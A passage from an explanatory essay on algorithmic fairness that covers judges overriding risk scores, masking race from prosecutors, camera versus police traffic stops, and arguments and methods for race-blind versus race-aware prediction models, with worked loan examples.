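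The recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. So a race-blind score doesn't make a decision race-blind if the person using it can see the defendant.

In Virginia, judges used a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score changed sentences but did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety, because judges systematically departed from its recommendations. An earlier version of the study found that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. A judge may reasonably consider young people less blameworthy, so some of these departures reflected aims that the score ignored. According to the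 Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson and Doleac also found racial disparities in the score itself.

In one bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

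### Hiding race from prosecutors

A more direct test of colour-blindness is to hide race from the people who make the decision. Prosecutors usually decide whether to charge someone after reading a police report, which mentions names, descriptions and places. In *Blind Justice* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues built software that replaced these details with labels such as "[Victim 1]" and "[neighborhood]". It hid the race of everyone in the report, including victims. In the death-penalty study behind *McCleskey*, the victim's race mattered more than the defendant's.

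Prosecutors at a large American district attorney's office read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, they read the full file, made a final decision and explained any change. The masking software hid race fairly well. A member of the research team who read the masked reports could tell which of two cases involved a Black suspect about 70% of the time, while a model that knew only the alleged crimes scored 63% on an equivalent measure.

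Prosecutors charged 57% of the roughly 400 masked cases and 52% of the unmasked cases. For cases with Black suspects, the rates were 52% with masking and 56% without. After adjusting for differences between cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect of masking overall. But the sample was small, and the estimate was consistent with effects ranging from a 40% fall to a 40% rise in the odds of a charge. There was also little evidence of racial bias in the office before the experiment, so there may have been no bias for masking to remove.

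In their preliminary decisions, prosecutors favoured charges in 68% of masked cases, but they charged 57% after seeing the full files. They may have expected the full files to contain more evidence, or chosen "probably charge" when unsure. They may also have felt less sympathy for an unnamed suspect, in which case masking would make decisions harsher for everyone.

Since 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial decision without seeing race, names or skin colour, under a law it passed unanimously in 2022. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, report that 29 of the state's 58 counties said they used the researchers' own software, which masked 119,030 cases in 2025. Five counties said they were not complying with the law.

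Walia and colleagues tested how much information about race remained by having a language model look for clues, such as accents, cars and places of work, in 1,445 police reports from 36 states. They then measured how well the clues could tell white from non-white suspects within the same county, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing.

| What the reader can see | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
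|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| The report after the masking that California requires | 0.702 |
| The report after the software's additional masking of places, hairstyle and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only the alleged crime, the county's population and basic features of the report | 0.529 |

The law's masking therefore leaves a good deal of information about race, and the additional masking removes about 43% of what remains above the minimum. Further masking would eventually remove facts that prosecutors need. For example, a victim's words may reveal a dialect, but a prosecutor has to read them. The test measures what a model can infer, and experienced local prosecutors may do better or worse. A prosecutor who knows that most local suspects are Black might also assume that every masked suspect is.

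Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, to test whether California's masking changes who gets charged. They planned to cover 49,000 cases at five sites, which would give the trial about an 81% chance of detecting the effect if masking removed nine tenths of a 2.75-point racial gap in charging rates. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had finished, but did not give its results.

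### Speed cameras and police stops

Speed cameras in Chicago offer another comparison, because they measure a car's speed and don't react to the driver's appearance. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues used phone location data from about 46 million trips to estimate the racial mix of drivers on the city's roads. They then compared it with the racial mix of drivers who got camera tickets and of those whom police stopped.

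*Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024) reports that on roads where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of camera tickets but made up about 70% of police stops. On roads where half of the drivers were white, white drivers received about half of the camera tickets but made up less than 20% of police stops. Police also stopped Black drivers more often for moving violations, so the disparity doesn't come only from stops about licence plates, registration or equipment, which made up over half of Chicago's stops in 2023.

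The comparison is imperfect because race was measured in two ways. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, police reports list the driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers had to infer it from the census tract where the city mailed the ticket. As the North Carolina voter data showed, inferring race from an address can shrink or inflate the measured gap. But only a very large error would explain a difference of 16 points for Black drivers and about 30 for white drivers.

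Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, analysed 2.7 million tickets issued to Chicago households between 2016 and 2019. After accounting for traffic and location, they found no significant difference in tickets per passing vehicle between cameras in majority-Black and majority-white areas. Levinson's conclusion that cameras "don't have racial bias" is true only in this narrow sense. Households in majority-Black areas still received more tickets, even after adjusting for income, household size and the number of cameras nearby. Ionescu (2022), in *Chicago Traffic Cameras Issue Most Tickets to Black and Latino Drivers*, reports a ProPublica finding that the ticketing rate in majority-Black and Latino postcodes was twice the rate in white ones.

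How much and where people drive may explain some of the difference. Households with more jobs or fewer supermarkets nearby tended to get more tickets. Sutton and Tilahun had no direct measure of how far people drove, so they couldn't establish how much of the remaining gap came from driving.

The city's choice of camera sites also mattered. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up 12.8% of the city's red-light cameras but issued 32% of red-light tickets. About 21% of the red-light cameras in majority-Black areas were that close to a freeway, compared with 10% in majority-white and other areas. Sutton and Tilahun recommend that the city review those cameras and set fines according to how dangerous each violation is, neither of which would require knowing a driver's race.

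## The arguments for race-blind rules and for using race to correct a model

Supporters and critics of race-blind rules could agree on remedies that need no data on race, such as a review of Chicago's red-light cameras. They disagree when a remedy does require such data, and about whether a race-blind system that leaves a gap needs a remedy at all. A defender of race-blind rules can argue like this:

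1. It is wrong to judge a person by race, whatever the aim.
2. A procedure that leaves race out judges nobody by race.
3. People who run such a procedure do no wrong if a racial gap remains.

On this view, a procedure that leaves out race is fair. In *Proceed with Caution*, the philosophers Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) call the core of this position the Restricted Inputs Strategy and reject it. They say its supporters usually regard leaving out race as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. The claim about remaining racial gaps turns that modest position into a defence of any race-blind system.

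### Judging a person by race

The writer Coleman Hughes argues in *The End of Race Politics* (2024) that we should treat people without regard to race in public policy and private life, and that governments should help poor people because they are poor. The principle has intuitive appeal for risk scores, because a court that considers a defendant's race holds him partly to account for what other people of his race have done.

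Every predictive score judges people by what others like them did. A 19-year-old defendant gets a high score because other 19-year-olds reoffended. Judging people by their group is therefore not enough reason to exclude race, and defenders of race-blind rules have to explain why race is special. One answer is historical, since governments used racial categories to enslave and segregate people. Another is practical, since a ban without exceptions is easier to enforce than a rule that trusts officials to recognise benign uses. The practical answer depends on the ban's consequences, so evidence about them could overturn it.

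Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested which kind of reason people hold. In July 2020 they asked a representative sample of 1,009 American adults to choose between two tools for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial, one that ignored race and one that used it. With no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, and 76% of those chose the strongest preference on the scale. When asked about gender instead, 65% preferred the blind tool.

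Other participants first read a short passage presenting some experts' view that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence of danger in a Black man than in a white man. According to the passage, a race-blind tool would treat the two alike and overestimate the Black man's risk. Average support rose to around zero on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the race-specific one). The passage had a similar effect on 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

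A third set of participants saw hypothetical release figures. The blind tool always released 50 of every 100 defendants in each group, and the race-specific tool released between 30 and 70 of every 100 Black defendants. Support for using race rose with the number of Black defendants the race-specific tool released. When it released fewer of them than the blind tool, the answers were almost the same as those given with no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people start out assuming that a tool with access to race will hurt Black defendants, and prefer a blind tool for that reason.

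Some of the shift probably occurred because the passage gave only one side of the argument. But the release figures never raised support for using race as much as the passage did, even when the race-specific tool released 70 of every 100 Black defendants. The researchers suspect that participants found the examples in the passage easier to relate to. Another possible reason is that the passage described a mistake that data on race could correct, while the figures showed only a different split of releases. Many participants who chose the race-specific tool after reading the passage praised its accuracy, and hardly any mentioned releasing more Black defendants. People may accept using race to fix an error more readily than using it to change release numbers.

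These findings count against the assumption that the public firmly believes judging by race is always wrong, but they cannot establish whether it is. Even participants who said they cared about treating people as individuals moved towards the race-specific tool after reading the passage, though less than those who cared about outcomes.

### Whether a blind procedure avoids judging by race

The best defence of race-blind models is that changing the race on an applicant's record never changes the model's output, while no human interviewer could prove the same about their own decisions.

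But in the district example, more than half of the weight on an applicant's address came from the link between the district and group B. The race-blind lender penalised everyone who lived there for that link, including members of group A. It is more accurate to say that the model judges people partly by their neighbours' race than to say that it judges nobody by race.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call this the redundant encoding problem and give local temperature as an example. Lenders once refused loans in many Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Those neighbourhoods now have more heat-radiating pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter than others. A model could use temperature to predict default, and a designer looking for proxies would probably not exclude it.

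Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's main objection is about procedure, where race-blind rules look strongest. Philosophers widely agree that a just procedure must treat like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe a mortgage lender with four applicants who all have the same high risk of default. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't get affordable childcare. Two are a couple from a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools. The fourth has had no comparable disadvantage. The lender's software treats all four alike because it considers only their risk. They argue that the cases are not alike, because injustice explains the risk in three of them, and that a lender without that information can't tell which cases are similar or know whether it is treating people fairly. They consider this worse than the problem of proxies, because it would remain even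 if a designer could remove every proxy.

The argument depends on what makes two loan applications alike. If the lender's only legitimate concern is repayment, four applicants with equal risk are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that a private lender also shapes society and shares some duty not to compound old injustices. They don't say how much extra risk the lender should accept for the single mother, and approving a loan that she will probably fail to repay could leave her worse off. The differences between her and the fourth applicant also concern childcare, which a lender could record without recording race. Their argument therefore supports collecting more information about people's circumstances at least as strongly as it supports collecting data on race.

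Corbett-Davies and Goel would include race where it improves a forecast. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would also take into account what happened to people in the past, whether or not it helps to predict anything.

### Responsibility for the gap that remains

A decision-maker can say that it didn't create the differences between applicants, which have many innocent causes. The law professor Gail Heriot has made this argument against the effects standard, arguing that almost any job requirement will have an unequal effect on some group. If society owes people compensation for past injustice, it also seems fairer to charge taxpayers than whichever lender happens to receive the application.

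Kim raises the opposing concern in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. A model may predict more defaults among Black borrowers because employers discriminate against them and pay them less. The prediction is statistically sound, but a lender that acts on it passes on the effects of the employers' discrimination. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that neutral treatment can itself insult people. A public body that acts as if everyone had started from a fair position tells those who started from an unfair one that their experience isn't real.

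Critics in sociology have a further explanation for why the innocent account persuades so many people. Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's book *Racism Without Racists* describes four habits of argument that make racial inequality look reasonable without open hostility. People appeal to equal opportunity while ignoring past exclusion ("abstract liberalism"), treat segregation as something that just happens ("naturalization"), blame gaps on the poorer group's culture ("cultural racism"), or concede that discrimination exists but say it no longer matters much ("minimization").

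Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, finds similar habits in research on algorithms. Researchers write "bias" even when racism is the only bias that motivated their work. A discussion of whether a health-care algorithm discriminates against Black patients turns into one about whether correcting it would be unfair to white patients. Watson-Daniels argues that this can happen without anyone intending harm, and that scientists may be especially prone to it because race-neutrality resembles objectivity.

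Bonilla-Silva's categories help explain why people find an argument comfortable, but they can't show that it is false. A white patient who loses a place in a care programme may reasonably ask whether the correction was fair. The categories are most useful where an argument contains a checkable factual claim. For instance, discriminatory housing policy is well documented, so anyone who treats the racial mix of a district as natural is mistaken.

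How much blame a firm bears also depends on what it could have changed. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm didn't make Black patients poorer or sicker, but it chose to predict spending instead of illness. A hospital that hires only licensed nurses has a much more plausible claim to innocence, because it can't waive the licence requirement.

### When leaving race out costs almost nothing

Race-blind rules also have an empirical defence that does not depend on these moral claims. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they could use a protected attribute such as race or sex. For race, they used census records of Black and white Americans, about 1.4 million people to predict who earns over $50,000 and 2.8 million to predict who has a job. Leaving out race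 reduced the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions by around 20%, with virtually no loss of accuracy. Leaving out sex reduced the gap between men and women by as much as 80%.

Two pieces of arithmetic explain how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts "yes" for anyone whose chance of a high income is at least 50%. For people with a 52% chance, "yes" is right 52 times in 100 and "no" is right 48 times, so reversing the prediction costs only four correct answers per 100 people. In general,

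loss of accuracy = share of people reversed × 2 × (distance of their chance from 50%).

If a tenth of the population has a 52% chance of a favourable outcome, reversing their predictions lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 × 2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percentage points. If those people all belong to a group that makes up a quarter of the population, the group's rate of favourable predictions changes by 40 percentage points. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate but treat a group very differently.

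The other piece concerns logistic regression, the kind of model in the first loan example. When it has race or sex as an input, it adds the same amount to z for every member of a group. Lowering z by 0.75 takes one person's probability from 95% to 90% but another's from 68% to 50%. The change in probability is largest near the cut-off, where it affects the most decisions.

Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York census data and a model that predicts high earnings from education and sex. The model required about a master's degree to predict a high income for a woman, but an associate's degree, a two-year qualification, for a man. It predicted high incomes for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. When sex was removed from the model, those figures became 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Removing sex reduced the model's accuracy from 70.0%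 to 69.9%.

A lender wouldn't use a 50% cut-off or weigh both kinds of mistake equally. The argument about close cases still applies, because a loan right at the most profitable cut-off earns nothing on average, so approving or refusing it makes little difference to profit. A bigger limitation is that Höltgen and Oliver compared blind models only with models that take the attribute as an ordinary input, not with methods that use data on race to reduce a gap. They say that leaving an attribute out is not enough to ensure fairness and recommend testing models both with and without it.

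### Training with race and scoring without it

Some race-aware methods use data on race to train a model but ignore each person's race when scoring them. Yang and Dobbie propose two such methods for courts in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. They surveyed the predictive tools that American criminal justice agencies commonly use and found that all exclude race.

The "colorblinding-inputs" method fits a model that includes race alongside the other inputs, so that the weights on those inputs don't pick up the effect of race by proxy. The designer keeps those weights and, when scoring, replaces each person's race with the average for the whole population. Everyone gets the same adjustment for race, so nobody's own race affects the score.

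The loan example needs a second input to show the difference this makes. Suppose the true risk of default is

risk = 0.05 + 0.02x + 0.03m + 0.04r,

where x is 1 for people in the district, m is 1 for people with a late payment and r is 1 for members of group B. As before, the groups are the same size, and 80% of B and 20% of A live in the district. Half of the people in each group have a late payment, wherever they live. The corrected score puts r at 0.5 for everyone. The lender refuses anyone above 9.5%.

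| Applicant | Race-blind score | Decision | Score at average race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the district, no late payment | 5.8% | approve | 7% | approve |
| Outside the district, late payment | 8.8% | approve | 10% | refuse |
| In the district, no late payment | 10.2% | refuse | 9% | approve |
| In the district, late payment | 13.2% | refuse | 12% | refuse |

The race-blind model penalizes living in the district more than paying late, so the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. After the correction, the model penalizes paying late more, and the lender approves half of each group. The default rate among approved borrowers rises from 7.3% to 8.0%.

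Whether that increase is a real cost depends on why members of B show an extra four points of risk. If they have smaller savings, which the lender doesn't record, the lender will lose money. If the old records overstated B's defaults, the corrected choices are better than the records suggest. The method gives the same scores in both cases, so somebody has to investigate the cause.

Yang and Dobbie's other method, "minorities-as-whites", fits the model only to white defendants' records and uses it to score everyone. Inputs can't act as proxies for race in data that cover a single race. But the method can make predictions for minorities less accurate when an input predicts risk differently in different groups. In the earlier example, a late payment added 6 points of risk in the majority group and 2 in the minority, and a race-blind model added 5.2 for everyone. A model trained only on the majority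 would add 6 for everyone, even further from the correct 2 for the minority. The same would happen with arrest records if police arrest Black people for minor violations that they overlook in white people.

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on data from New York City's pretrial system and found that each substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. They argue that both methods satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but the courts have not settled the question.

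### Rebalancing the training data

A designer can also change how much each old record counts, most simply by counting a small group's records more heavily. In the late-payment example, 80% of borrowers came from group A and 20% from group B. Counting each B record four times makes the groups equal, and the weight on a late payment falls from 5.2 points to 4. That is 2 points too high for B, down from 3.2, and 2 points too low for A, up from 0.8. Blattner and Nelson got little from this remedy in mortgage lending because their problem was thin credit files, and counting a record more heavily adds no information to it.

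Another version, developed by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, adjusts records by race and outcome together. Each record gets the weight

(share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 loans to each group, with 10 defaults in A and 20 in B. Group B received half of the loans, 15% of all loans defaulted, and B's defaults make up 10% of all loans, so each default in B gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 0.75. Each default in A gets 1.5, and repaid loans are weighted by the same method. Both groups then have a weighted default rate of 15%, so race no longer predicts default in the weighted data. An input like the supermarket, which predicted default only because it was linked to race, no longer predicts it either, and nobody has to identify it as a proxy.

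This correction makes sense if the groups' true default rates are equal and the records are wrong. If the records are right, the lender has trained its model on false data and will probably underestimate risk in B and overestimate it in A.

### Using race openly in college admissions

A model can also use an applicant's own race when it scores him. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a designer who cares about equity should still build the most accurate predictor, with race as an input. The designer should then address equity when deciding how to use the predictions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

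According to Inside Higher Ed (2023), researchers tested the idea on college admissions with data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, using algorithms that predicted from grades and test scores who would do well at college. One model was blind to race, another used data adjusted so that Black and white applicants had the same average school results, and a third used race as an input. The model that used race admitted a more racially diverse class than the race-blind one, and fewer students who went on to earn low college grades. At the same average grade, it admitted a substantially larger share of Black students.

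The race-aware model did better because the same school record predicted different college grades for Black and white students. If test scores are the best guide for white applicants and school grades are the best guide for Black applicants, a race-blind model trained mostly on white students will rely on test scores. It will choose Black applicants who test well over others who would have got better grades at college. With race as an input, a model can rank Black applicants by whatever predicts their own success. The preprocessed version adjusted the averages, which doesn't fix the ranking within a group.

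Race-blind models may also be less consistent. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) trained ranking models repeatedly on different random samples of the same applicants. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants were always in the top fifth. Removing race made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

By contrast, *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez 2025), a study from the testing company ACT, concludes that leaving race and ethnicity out of models of first-year grades introduces no notable bias and may improve fairness. ACT sells admissions tests, so it benefits if colleges trust race-blind predictions based on them. Both results can be right, because Sanchez asked whether predictions were fair to each group, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues asked how many Black students a college could admit without lowering its standard.

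Since the 2023 Harvard decision, American colleges can no longer act on the race-aware result.

### When data on race hurt the disadvantaged group

Including race as an input does not always help the group it is meant to help. The American Educational Research Association's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* warns that colleges using such models for admissions could reject minority applicants because earlier students of the same race did less well. This is why the separate thresholds matter. A college that included race in the prediction and then admitted everyone above a single cut-off could end up with fewer Black students than before.

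The loan algebra gives a way to tell in advance which way race will push a score. In the model risk = a + bx + cr, the race-blind score already includes c times the share of group B among people with the same record. Adding race therefore changes the score of a member of B by

c × (share of group A among people with the same record).

If c is positive, every member of B gets a higher risk score, and the increase is largest for those whose records look most like A's. In the district example, members of B who lived outside the district went from 5.8% to 9%, and the lender refused them. If c is negative, using race lowers their scores. An ordinary audit that compares outcomes for members of each group with the same race-blind score shows the sign of c.

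The answer can vary even within one system. Adding race to PATTERN, the federal prison tool, would have lowered Black prisoners' scores where the tool overpredicted their reoffending and raised them where it underpredicted. The sign of c can also be misleading if the label is biased. If police are more likely to rearrest Black people who reoffend, c will look larger than it is, and a race-aware model will explicitly penalise Black people for the extra arrests.

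As the diabetes example showed, a higher score is harmful only if it leads to something worse. Under a plan by Austria's employment service, a higher risk score would have meant losing help. The service designed a model that estimated each job seeker's prospects. It lowered the estimate for women, and lowered it further for care duties, but only for women. The group with the worst estimated prospects, which would have included 5% of women and 3% of men, would not get costly job training. Defenders said the model reflected people's real chances in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, the service had not put it into use.

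Höltgen and Oliver approximated the Austrian system with Swiss records. When they used boosted decision trees, a more flexible method than logistic regression, the model with gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the group denied training. The model without gender put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men in that group, and it ranked people by risk almost as well, with an AUC of 0.697 instead of 0.700.

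Nyarko and colleagues suggest that policymakers compare a model that uses the protected attribute with one that doesn't, and adopt the first only if it leaves the protected group better off. A committed defender of race-blind rules would object that this procedure chooses a model by its effect on one race. The researchers worry instead that ending the taboo on using protected attributes could give people who want to discriminate an excuse. They suggest keeping blind models as the default and requiring strong evidence from anyone who wants to depart from them.
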